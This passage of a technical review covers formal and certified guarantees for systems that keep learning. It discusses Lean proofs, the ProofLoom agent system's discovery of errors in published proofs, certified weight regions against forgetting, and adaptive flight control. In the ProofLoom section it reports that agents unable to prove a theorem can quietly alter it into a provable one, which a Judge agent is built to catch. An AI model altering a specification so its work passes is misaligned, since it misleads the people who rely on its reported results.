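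The program has to estimate c and ν from its recent errors, and it keeps ω between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lean has checked a proof that two estimates that affect each other will settle down if the effects are weak enough, but Singh has not formalized a proof that the program's estimates meet that theorem's conditions. The estimates also rely on a simplified value of c. In a simulation where half of the input directions never varied, the simplified value pushed ω to its upper limit, while the exact value would have kept it at the optimum of 0.02.

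The anchor partly protects cases that have left the stream, but A and B overlap. Once the examples of A have faded from the learner's memory, changing B's target from −1 to −2 lowers the output for A by 0.5, and the tracking formula doesn't count this as an error.

### Errors in published proofs

*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, September 2026) describes a system of AI agents that formalizes whole convergence proofs. It takes a published algorithm, its theorem and the written proof, and builds the necessary definitions and lemmas in Lean. The team applied it to 33 algorithms, 22 of them from one textbook, and it produced 490,693 lines of code with no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

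An agent that cannot prove a theorem can change it into one that is provable. One of the agents, called Judge, therefore compares every change to a theorem or definition with the published source. In a test on 43 difficult points, the full system proposed one wrong repair, compared with six without Judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Judge is itself a language model and that repeated errors could shift a theorem away from its source. Lean experts, assisted by an AI reviewer, gave ProofLoom's work an average of 6.3 out of 7 on textbook algorithms and 6.4 on research papers, compared with 4.9 and 5.0 for the best competing system.

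The work also exposed 28 discrepancies in the published sources, affecting 22 of the 33 formalizations. One is in Guanghui Lan's textbook on stochastic optimization, where a corollary applies a general theorem to a particular learning rate but drops a factor. The counterexample minimizes 100x for x between 0 and 1, starting from x = 1 with a rate of 1/4. Each step multiplies x by 3/4, so the average excess loss over the first four points is about 68. This exceeds the corollary's bound of 57 but not the general theorem's bound of 103.

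Another concerns sharpness-aware minimization, a method that trains networks to keep their loss low when the weights change slightly. Its generalization theorem assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the weights does not lower the average loss, but the proof applies this assumption to smaller noise. Wang and colleagues give a one-weight example in which the assumption holds for the larger noise but not for the smaller. The loss is 0.4 without noise, rises to an average of 0.473 with noise of standard deviation 2, and falls to an average of 0.382 with noise of standard deviation about 0.75.

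Some discrepancies affect whether a theorem applies to the program people run. In the paper on MARS, a method for training large models, the algorithm limits the size of a correction at each step, but part of the convergence proof omits this limit. For another optimizer, Lion, the stated conditions allow learning rates too small to achieve the claimed speed.

Many of the 28 discrepancies are faulty steps or missing assumptions rather than false theorems, and the system repaired several of them. In three cases, the original authors had already corrected the problem in a later revision.

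### The falling cost of formal proof

Less than a year earlier, Zhang had judged that language models could not do such work alone. They could find existing lemmas in Lean's library and prove small new ones, but they still seemed unable to turn an informal theorem into a precise formal one or design a framework to support its proof. Zhang began the project with no knowledge of Lean and spent three months on it part-time, with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. About a tenth of the code, some 1,000 lines, was devoted to one identity about averages in a Markov chain that is obvious to a human reader.

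*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) had produced about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory by February 2026, in roughly 500 supervised hours. People planned the proofs and broke them into lemmas, and Claude wrote the code. In ProofLoom, agents did both the planning and the coding. Its main comparison gave each algorithm a limit of 48 hours, and people intervened only to fix the infrastructure. Zhang's judgement is therefore out of date for theorems that already have a written proof.

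Hours are a better measure of progress than line counts, because a good proof may be short and agents can write needlessly long ones. Checking finished code takes very little time. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that Lean verified a 7,384-line project about an accelerated form of gradient descent in 155 seconds.

Experts still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one. Singh used AI assistants for the Lean code and had two other people audit it before release. Their comments led to the non-vacuity witnesses and to several more general theorems.

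### Nonlinear networks on drifting streams

We have not yet found a computer-checked theorem about a nonlinear network that trains on a drifting data stream, though one may exist. Several of the components such a theorem would need exist separately.

| Checked work | Model or loss | Stream or target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vajjha and colleagues | A single number | Fixed target, noise that averages zero | Converges eventually |
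| Zhang | Linear model, or a table of values | Markov chain that never changes | Converges eventually |
| Irving | Convex losses | Any stream | Bounded regret after T steps |
| Singh | Linear regression | Steady drift, with the probability theory on paper | Best length of memory |
| Wang and colleagues | Various, including nonconvex losses | Mostly fixed problems | Mostly convergence bounds |

The nonconvex results come closest to covering neural networks, but such guarantees usually show only that the gradient becomes small on a fixed problem. Extending them to problems that drift would require smoothness assumptions that real networks satisfy and a measure of success other than tracking error.

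An operator also needs to know how long adaptation takes, and a proof of eventual convergence gives no time limit. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025) proved versions of Dvoretzky's theorem with explicit rates of convergence in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes*. They have done the same for the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which Zhang's proof uses. Their proofs are not computer-checked, but they conjecture that a proof assistant that included these results could generate rates automatically from suitable convergence proofs.

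Even then, a tracking theorem would not limit forgetting unless it covered the old cases. The simple bound covers them by limiting the rise in loss on any old case to G²S, where G is an upper bound on the length of the gradients and S is the summed learning rate. Proving this bound in Lean should be fairly easy for networks with smooth losses. Proving a useful value of G for a network with billions of weights would be much harder, because G depends on the particular network as well as the learning rule.

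## Certifying that an update keeps earlier behaviour

The bound G²S limits learning as tightly as it limits forgetting. In a less restrictive method, the operator specifies the behaviour to preserve and computes in advance a certified region, a set of weight values that all provably meet the specification. Whenever a training step takes the weights outside the region, the program moves them back to the nearest point in it, which is called projection. The guarantee holds for any data and any learning rate because it depends only on whether the weights are in the region.

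Suppose the three-weight model's output for A must stay within 0.1 of its target, 1. That output is w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at 0.5. If each stays within 0.05 of its starting value, their sum stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The third weight doesn't affect A, so it can take any value. The allowed weights form a box, and projecting onto it means clipping each weight to its interval.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B would take the weights to (0.5, 0.35, −0.15). Clipping changes only the second weight, returning it to 0.45. Later steps keep moving the second weight below 0.45, and clipping returns it each time, while the third weight falls until training stops at (0.5, 0.45, −1.45). B's output is then exactly −1 and A's is 0.95, whereas A's output fell to 0.25 without the box. If a corrupted batch sent every weight to a million, clipping would bring A's output back to 1.1,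 but B's output would still be about a million because the specification doesn't cover B.

Elastic weight consolidation also preserved A here, but a strong enough gradient from new data can overcome its penalty, whereas a box sets fixed limits on the weights. Both methods do badly on C = (0, 1, 0) with target −1. The box keeps the second weight from going below 0.45, so C's output barely moves from 0.5. Any box that contained both the starting point and the joint solution (2, −1, 0) would also contain (2, 0.5, 0), where A's output is 2.5. A region with slanted sides could include the first two points without the third, but it would require more complicated calculations.

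### Bounding the output for a whole box

In a network with several layers, finding the exact set of safe weights is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead use interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the output that hold for every set of weights in a box. It starts from a fixed input and works through the network one layer at a time. If a weight lies within r of c, and the signal it multiplies lies within s of x, their product lies within

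cx ± (|c|s + r|x| + rs)

The term |c|s passes on uncertainty from earlier layers, r|x| adds the uncertainty in this weight, and rs accounts for the two combined. For example, multiplying a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 by a signal between 1.8 and 2.2 gives 2 ± 0.42. The program adds these ranges for each unit. Common activation functions such as max(0, z) never fall as z rises, so applying the function to both ends of a unit's range gives the range of its output.

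For a classifier, the last step compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the right class's score is still higher, no weights in the box can misclassify that example. The certified accuracy is the share of examples that pass this test. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same procedure to bound how much the loss on a test example could change if a limited number of training examples were different.

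### Searching for a useful region

Elmecker-Plakolm's team define a certified region T as a connected set that contains the current weights and satisfies

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ in T

where θ is a set of weights, φ is 1 if the network gets example (x, y) wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and δ is the highest acceptable error rate. A region that contains only the current weights meets this definition but allows no learning, so they look for a large one. Their program tries to maximise

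size of T + λ(δ − certified error)

by alternately adjusting the intervals and the multiplier λ, which rises when the certified error exceeds δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the average probability of the right answer in its place. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

The largest region isn't necessarily the most useful. In the three-weight model, widening the interval for the third weight could increase the region's size without limit. In one of the team's searches, the region was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the versions that allowed the best accuracy on the next task had appeared early. Later iterations seem to have widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the intervals of weights the next task needed stayed narrow. The program therefore saves a series of regions. It can project each update onto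 the nearest one or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on current data.

A few examples of the next task help even more. In a test on handwritten digits, a region found without guidance allowed only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. Fixing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39 per cent. Using examples of the second task to choose which 82.5 per cent of weights to fix raised it to 73 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. A poor choice of weights would reduce learning but would not invalidate the certificate.

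The definition concerns the average over all possible examples, while the program can test only a sample. If N independent examples produce a certain certified accuracy, the true figure is lower by no more than

√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

except with probability β. For a 1 per cent risk, the margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples, so certifying 90 per cent accuracy requires 94.8 per cent on the sample. With only 30 examples of a rare case, the margin is 28 points. The formula also assumes that nobody used those examples to choose the region. In the published pseudocode, the same dataset goes into both the training and the search, so an operator who wants the guarantee to hold strictly should certify the finished region on fresh examples.

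### Results on images and text

On Split-MNIST, a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer learned five pairs of digits in sequence. When the network was given the pair a test image came from, every method tested retained the earlier pairs well. When it had to choose among all ten digits, or classify a digit as odd or even, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and other uncertified methods in both cases, and retained the first task better in the odd-or-even test. Their method took 43 seconds to train on two tasks, compared with 16 for plain gradient descent. Searching for the region took about half of the extra time.

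For Split-CIFAR10, which uses photographs, they trained all of ResNet18 on the first task and then retrained only the classifier at the end of the network. In the version with two broad categories, animals and other objects, the method's observed accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than their observed accuracy, as expected of a worst-case figure.

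In the language tests, the team froze even more of the network. They took five models that turn a text into a list of numbers and trained only one linear layer on those lists to recognise hate speech. They certified the layer's accuracy on the original dataset and then trained it on five others. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint, but the certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep substantial accuracy on the old one. The guarantees were also useful in a similar test, in which a classifier of English reviews learned other languages.

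These are favourable conditions for interval bounds. In a single linear layer, each weight affects only one class's score, so the bounds are exact for any one example. The layer also has only a few thousand weights, even when the frozen language model has billions. The experiments therefore show that an operator can certify updates to a small component attached to a large model, which is much easier than certifying updates to the model itself.

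Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) had already confined weights to intervals in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. Their method, InterContiNet, also works on all the shared layers. It trains the weights, starts with wide intervals around them, and shrinks the intervals until it can guarantee a chosen share of the network's training accuracy. The next table gives average test accuracy after five tasks, in per cent, and the share that the method guaranteed for each task.

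| Data and test | Plain gradient descent | Elastic weight consolidation | InterContiNet | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pair known | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 90 |
| Digits, odd or even | 64.6 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 80 |
| Digits, all ten | 19.0 | 18.9 | 40.7 | 80 |
| Photographs, pair known | 64.7 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 10 |
| Photographs, two labels | 69.2 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 10 |
| Photographs, all ten | 15.6 | 11.8 | 19.1 | 10 |

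In the third row, InterContiNet's low accuracy comes mostly from failing to learn. If the first pair of digits kept the guaranteed 80 per cent, the other four pairs can't have averaged more than about 31 per cent. The guarantees for photographs are very weak, because keeping a tenth of the accuracy on a choice between two classes is much worse than guessing.

Certified accuracy can also be far below observed accuracy. On pictures of clothing, InterContiNet reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on the first task. When Wołczyk and colleagues guaranteed 95 per cent of that accuracy, the certified minimum was about 90.5 per cent. When they guaranteed only 5 per cent of it, the minimum was about 5 per cent, yet first-task accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout. They computed these guarantees on training data, without a correction for sampling.

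### Specifications other than accuracy

An operator may care more about a few strict rules than about average accuracy. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, use "regression" as software engineers do, to mean an update that breaks something that used to work. One of their specifications forbids an aircraft collision-avoidance network from giving one kind of advice throughout a range of flight conditions. Others require that slight changes to an image don't change its label, or that changing only a person's recorded gender doesn't change a prediction about income.

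For each rule, a verification program computes a range for every unit in the network that contains the unit's value for all the inputs the rule covers. During retraining, Pham and Sun add a few of these inputs, labelled by the old network, and penalise unit values that fall outside their ranges. They then verify the network again and, if a rule no longer holds, try to restore it by adjusting the units' constant terms. Unlike a certified region, this method doesn't guarantee in advance that an update will pass.

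| Network | Rules at the start | Kept by plain retraining | Kept with added inputs only | Kept by the full method | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 46.9 | 74.7 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9 | 82.6 |

The added inputs, a small form of replay, were the main reason the networks kept their earlier behaviour. Only one of the 45 networks needed the final adjustment, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

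A longer test with digits shows that a network can forget whole classes of digits even when every certified label still holds. Pham and Sun certified the labels of 25 images of 0 and 1, then retrained the network on four more pairs of digits in turn. At the end, all 25 certified labels still held. The network recognised 64 per cent of zeros, 78 per cent of ones and over 95 per cent of the most recent digits, 8 and 9, but none of the digits from 2 to 7.

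*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning. In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, and the holes then move. The specification requires the agent to prefer a safe move in every position where some move on the old map is unsafe. If a position has at most M safe moves, a total probability above M/(M + 1) for those moves is sufficient, because at least one of them then has a probability above 1/(M + 1) and every unsafe move has a probability below 1/(M + 1). The grid has few enough positions to check them all, so the guarantee needs no correction for sampling.

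In the other task, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. The table gives averages over repeated runs. Safety is the share of dangerous positions on the old map where the agent chose a safe move.

| Task and method | Safety, old map | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
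| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8 × 8, unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8 × 8, elastic weight consolidation | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, elastic weight consolidation | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

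SafeAdapt kept the agent safe in every run, and on Frozen Lake it also preserved most of the agent's ability to reach the goal. On Poisoned Apple, the agent stayed safe but forgot about half of the task. Its reward on the old map fell from 1.96 before retraining to 0.91 afterwards, exactly what it earned after unconstrained training. Anisimov and colleagues also note that the region is not guaranteed to contain a policy that reaches the goal on either map.

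### Why depth makes certification harder

Interval bounds get looser as they pass through more layers. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained networks, calls this the wrapping effect. The intervals record how far each signal can vary but not how signals vary together. If two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2.

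Such errors can multiply. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of signals by 45 degrees. The set of possible signals starts as a square and stays the same size, but the smallest upright square around the rotated one has sides √2 times as long. The bounds for the next layer are computed from that larger square, so they expand again. After ten layers the bounds are 32 times too wide, and after twenty about 1,000 times.

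Uncertainty in an early weight passes through all the later layers, so SafeAdapt's search has to give early weights very narrow intervals. It maximises the product of the interval widths, which in the rotating example would make an interval ten layers before the output roughly 32 times narrower than one at the end. Elmecker-Plakolm's team acknowledge that in a deep enough network the early layers can become effectively frozen, so only the last few can learn.

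More exact verification methods exist, but they require more computation. *InTAct* (Krukowski et al., 2025) protects each layer's response separately instead of carrying weight intervals through the whole network. This avoids much of the looseness in the bounds, but the guarantee applies only while activations stay within the ranges recorded on earlier tasks.

Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, creates a different problem because it rescales signals using running averages of recent data, which nobody can bound in advance. Wołczyk's team therefore used AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation. Even with AlexNet, some settings needed a learning rate of 10⁻²⁰ for the interval widths, which Elmecker-Plakolm's team take as a sign of numerical instability.

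AlexNet is the largest network certified in these studies with intervals through all its shared layers, but its guarantee was only a tenth of its accuracy. Among networks with a guaranteed share of 80 per cent or more, the largest is InterContiNet's digit classifier, which has two hidden layers of 400 units and about 480,000 weights. Pham and Sun's photograph network grew to about 1.9 million weights, but they had to verify it after retraining, and the rules covered only tiny changes to 25 images. SafeAdapt's networks had fewer than 100,000 weights. A language model with a billion weights is more than 2,000 times as large as InterContiNet's classifier and much deeper.

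### Boxes around language models

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confines far more weights than that, but to guarantee that the released model can be recovered. Developers often release a language model in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. The team let each weight move only within the interval that rounds to its original level, so an operator can always recover the released file exactly by rounding the weights again. They checked this for 24 billion of the 27 billion weights in one model.

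The box does not guarantee the model's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues say that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. After they projected a badly failed update into the box, every weight was within its interval, but the model's perplexity was 2.1 million, so it could barely predict text. A box built from rounding intervals is easy to compute because the calculation doesn't depend on what the network does.

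Other proposals for language models address behaviour directly, but part of their guarantee depends on measurement. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) penalises changes to the parts of a model that seem to control its refusals of harmful requests. If the penalty term is at most ε after training, the average probability of refusal has changed by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The operator must measure ε for each new version. The theorem also assumes that those parts do control refusals, which the paper supports with experiments but does not prove.

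A certified region's proof covers every point the weights can reach, whereas a simpler rule, such as blocking updates in the directions that currently affect refusals most, depends only on the current weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this simpler rule fails because the sensitive directions change as training moves the weights. The rule would also have missed the harm from the first step on B in the three-weight model, because A's gradient was zero at that point.

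### Adding tasks and following drift

When a network learns a new task, the operator can certify that task too and keep only the weights that satisfy both specifications. In the three-weight model, training on B inside A's box ended at (0.5, 0.45, −1.45). Requiring B's output to stay within 0.1 of −1 again allows two weights to move by 0.05 each. The intersection of the two boxes is

w₁ from 0.45 to 0.55, w₂ from 0.45 to 0.50, w₃ from −1.50 to −1.40

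The interval for the second weight has halved, and the third weight, which was free, can now hardly move. The joint solution (1, 0, −1) satisfies both specifications perfectly but lies outside the box. Further intersections can only shrink the box, which may eventually become too small for further learning.

How quickly this happens depends on the guarantee. InterContiNet was still learning new tasks at the end of a sequence of 20, but with a guaranteed share of only 5 per cent. Liu's team measured a similar loss of room in their rounding intervals. For models with 1.7 billion weights, they estimate that the box's total capacity is only 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task used, unless the operator rounds the weights again and releases a new file.

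Stored examples can give the weights back some room to move. Instead of intersecting old boxes, Elmecker-Plakolm's program can use examples from all earlier tasks to compute a new region around the current weights. In the three-weight model, an operator who kept A and B could first train on both until the weights were near (1, 0, −1), then draw a new box there. With 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed a standard replay method on the all-digits version of Split-MNIST. But an operator who keeps that many examples could also use ordinary replay, so certification mainly adds the guarantee.

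Drift can carry the best weights out of the region. If a weight can move by at most 0.05 and its target moves by 0.001 per step, the weight reaches the edge of the region after 50 steps. From then on, the tracking error grows at any learning rate. If the correct response to A has changed, the region also preserves the old response until someone withdraws the specification.

The sampling guarantee is similarly limited to new examples from the same distribution as the test sample, so a music recommender certified on a sample from July has no guarantee for Christmas songs. To protect behaviour on those songs, the operator would have to keep enough December examples to certify them separately, and accept a smaller region for the rest of the year.

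## Adaptive control: stability proofs for systems that never stop adjusting

An adaptive controller steers a machine whose behaviour is partly unknown, such as an aircraft with a damaged tail, and adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilot design in the 1950s, because fast aircraft fly in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed set of parameters. An early method, the MIT rule, used gradient descent on the error and could make the machine unstable. Engineers therefore turned to adjustment rules with proofs of stability.

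### A Lyapunov proof with one parameter

Suppose the state x of a machine changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control signal and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, x runs away when nothing controls it. The engineer wants x to follow a model x_m, which obeys dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is the pilot's command. The controller uses u = −kx + r. With k* = a + 1 in place of k, the machine would behave exactly like the model, but nobody knows a, so the controller has to adjust k as it goes.

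Let e = x − x_m. Control engineers call this the tracking error, but it measures behaviour and not the distance between weights, so "output error" is clearer. Substituting u into the first equation gives

de/dt = −e − (k − k*)x

The proof needs an energy-like function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, that is zero when both errors are zero and positive otherwise:

V = ½e² + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

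Here γ is the learning rate. The rate of change of V is

dV/dt = −e² − (k − k*)xe + (k − k*)(dk/dt)/γ

The middle term could be positive, and the controller cannot compute it without knowing k*. But the last two terms cancel if the controller follows the rule

dk/dt = γxe

which needs only measured quantities. Like gradient descent on a linear model, it multiplies the error by the input. What remains is dV/dt = −e², so V never rises, and both errors stay bounded for any positive γ. The squared output error, added up over all time, cannot exceed the starting value of V. If the command is bounded, e cannot change abruptly either, so it must go to zero.

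The proof does not guarantee that k reaches k*. Take a = 1, γ = 1 and no command, so that k* = 2. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, x rises to 1.41 and then decays to zero, while k settles at 2.41. Starting from x = 2 and k = 0, k settles at 3.24. Both values stabilise the machine, as does any k above 1. Once x is zero, it provides no more information for adjusting k. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) notes that neural controllers have the same problem, because good control removes the variation needed to tell one set of parameters from another.

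### Persistent excitation and bursts

With several parameters, write φ(t) for the list of inputs that multiply them. The parameters converge to their correct values only under persistent excitation, which requires some window length T and some α > 0 such that

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ⪰ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every t

In every window, the inputs must vary by at least α in every direction. In the three-weight model, input A alone determines only the sum of the first two weights. A and B together determine two sums, and a third independent input is needed to determine all three weights. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that without this condition a controller can have the wrong weights even when its output error is zero. If the network can't represent the machine exactly, the weights may also drift indefinitely while the output error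 stays bounded.

Anderson described how such drift can end in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). In an example of his that Annaswamy and Fradkov work through, a controller with two parameters tries to hold an output y at 1. The machine and controller together produce

yₜ₊₁ = gyₜ + h

where g and h depend on the controller's parameters. The correct setting is g = 0 and h = 1, but the output can sit at 1 whenever g + h = 1, so g = −0.95 and h = 1.95 looks just as good. Small disturbances can push the parameters along this line without any visible effect. If g reaches −1.1, every deviation changes sign and grows by 10 per cent per step, so a deviation of 0.01 reaches 1 in about 48 steps. These swings supply the missing information. The rule corrects the parameters, the output settles, and the drift can begin again. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive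 algorithms* (1997) constructs such bursts for a wide class of estimation algorithms and derives a limit on their worst-case performance.

A network trained on an unrepresentative stream also appears to work well until conditions change, but the mechanism differs from bursting. Before a burst, the parameters drift in a direction that the data do not constrain, whereas training on B in the three-weight model moves the weights in a direction that the data constrain. A's output falls because A shares one of those weights. A Lyapunov function based on the distance to the joint solution does not detect this drop, because that distance shrinks during training on B.

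A burst also corrects itself, because the controller's errors show up in its next measurements. A recommender that has forgotten Christmas songs gets no such correction until December. Its forgetting does no harm before then, though, whereas a controller with bad parameters can destroy the machine it is steering.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Around 1980 several groups proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. All the proofs assumed that the engineer knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control signal and the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption fails slightly. Their machine was

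y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

where s stands for d/dt. The controller's design took account only of the first factor. The second describes fast dynamics that die out about 15 times as quickly and hardly affect slow signals. Every real machine has something of the kind.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
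| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output settles into a steady oscillation, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1, the lag is half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. In the last row, the command is zero, so the output error equals the measured output y. The rule then becomes dk/dt = γy², and the feedback gain k can only rise. Any positive gain would be stable without the fast dynamics, but they make gains above about 17 unstable. While k drifts slowly, the measured error is about 3/(1 + 2k). It falls from 1.3 at the starting gain of 0.65 to less than 0.1 just before the failure, so an engineer watching the error would have thought the controller was improving.

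Rohrs and colleagues found that any persistent disturbance, however small, eventually causes instability. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so a disturbance one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as long, and a short test will not reveal the problem. They concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by Karl Åström. The machine in the counterexample violated one of the theorems' assumptions, so the counterexample did not refute them.

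### Dead zones, leakage and projection

A dead zone switches off learning while the output error is below a threshold. This stops the drift if the threshold is higher than any error the disturbance can cause by itself, but real errors below the threshold then go uncorrected.

Leakage pulls the parameter towards a reference value k₀:

dk/dt = γ(xe − σ(k − k₀))

where σ sets the strength of the pull. The Lyapunov calculation now gives

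dV/dt ≤ −e² − ½σ(k − k*)² + ½σ(k* − k₀)²

V falls whenever the errors are large, and a similar inequality holds with a bounded disturbance, so the parameter can no longer drift to infinity. But the last term remains, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the errors go to zero. In the example with a = 1, let k₀ = 0 and σ = 0.01. Whenever x gets small, k leaks down past 1 and x starts to grow again. After a long series of shrinking bursts, x settles at 0.1 instead of zero. With k₀ = 3, x goes to zero and k goes to 3, so the reference value k₀ should be a setting that is known to be safe.

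Annaswamy and Fradkov compare leakage to regularisation in machine learning, and the anchor in Singh's regression method works similarly. For a deployed network, the natural reference is its weights at release. Leakage would slowly pull weights no longer used by the stream back to their released values, but it does little to prevent interference. In the three-weight model, with σ = 0.01 and the starting weights as the reference, training on B still lowers A's output to about 0.25.

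Projection keeps the parameters within fixed limits, as certified regions do for a network's weights. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that adding projection to a standard controller for a machine with one state keeps everything bounded under any command. The proof covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Hussain's thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes practical stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem and proposes a solution for certain linear machines whose full state the controller can measure.

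### What averaging proves about slow adjustment

Another repair is to lower the learning rate. Averaging theory describes what happens when the parameters change much more slowly than the machine. With k held fixed, the machine settles into a regular response, and xe is averaged over that response. When γ is small, the real k stays close to the path this average predicts. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a 1986 result that uses persistent excitation to show that the averaged system converges exponentially, which makes the real system locally robust even to unmodelled dynamics.

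In the example with a = 1, suppose the command is a sine wave of frequency ω and X is the size of the resulting swings in x. The averaged rule is

dk/dt ≈ γX²(2 − k)/(2(1 + ω²))

so k approaches the correct value, 2, exponentially. Without a command, X is zero, nothing pulls k towards 2, and disturbances decide where it goes.

If the control signal passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the engineer has ignored, then by the same calculation k approaches about 2.4 when ω = 1, which is harmless, and 18 when ω = 5. With these lags, any gain above 16.2 is unstable, so the controller fails at ω = 5 for every learning rate γ, and lowering γ only delays the failure. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) identified this slow instability, in which adaptation makes the gain drift because of small ignored lags, as one that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

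Averaging therefore guarantees where slow learning leads, but the engineer has to check separately that the result is safe. Likewise, a deployed network that trains slowly on Christmas songs follows the average gradient for those songs, regardless of how this changes its other responses. The average gradient is harder to find for a neural controller because its weights influence the data it trains on. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* defines an equilibrium as a controller, together with the distribution of states it produces, for which the average gradient is zero. Its convergence guarantee covers only starting points near the equilibrium.

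### Neural networks in flight

NASA tested adaptive networks on a modified F-15 fighter in 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in all. The program changed the weights every 0.0125 seconds in proportion to the error times the input, with a damping term similar to leakage. It also used weight limits and dead zones, set at 120 per cent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

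The test froze one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Two pilots then flew in formation and rated the handling on a scale where lower is better and anything below 4 counts as good. The networks generally improved the pitch response, and in one case cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30 per cent. But they made sideways tracking worse for one pilot. In two of the failure tests, this pilot rated precise tracking at 4 and 3 without the networks, but rated its sideways component at 7 in both tests with the networks, because the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll.

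Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation largely to a weight in the pitch network, and calculated that raising the size of one roll weight from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 would have restored the desired response. That weight had not changed because the errors during the oscillation stayed inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction but also made the system more sensitive to small errors. The pilots had also adapted to the failure by moving the stick diagonally. This made pitch and roll vary together, which makes it harder to tell which weight is responsible for an error.

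*Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods but that this "was not conclusive". The engineers instead assumed that the network could send an extreme command at any moment. They ran it on a separate computer, limited the size and rate of change of its commands, and monitored the estimated load at 40 places on the airframe. If a command stayed too long at the moving limit, or a load exceeded its design value, the system faded to the conventional controller over one second. They tested that even a worst-case command would disturb the aircraft by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. The limiter disengaged the network 14 times.

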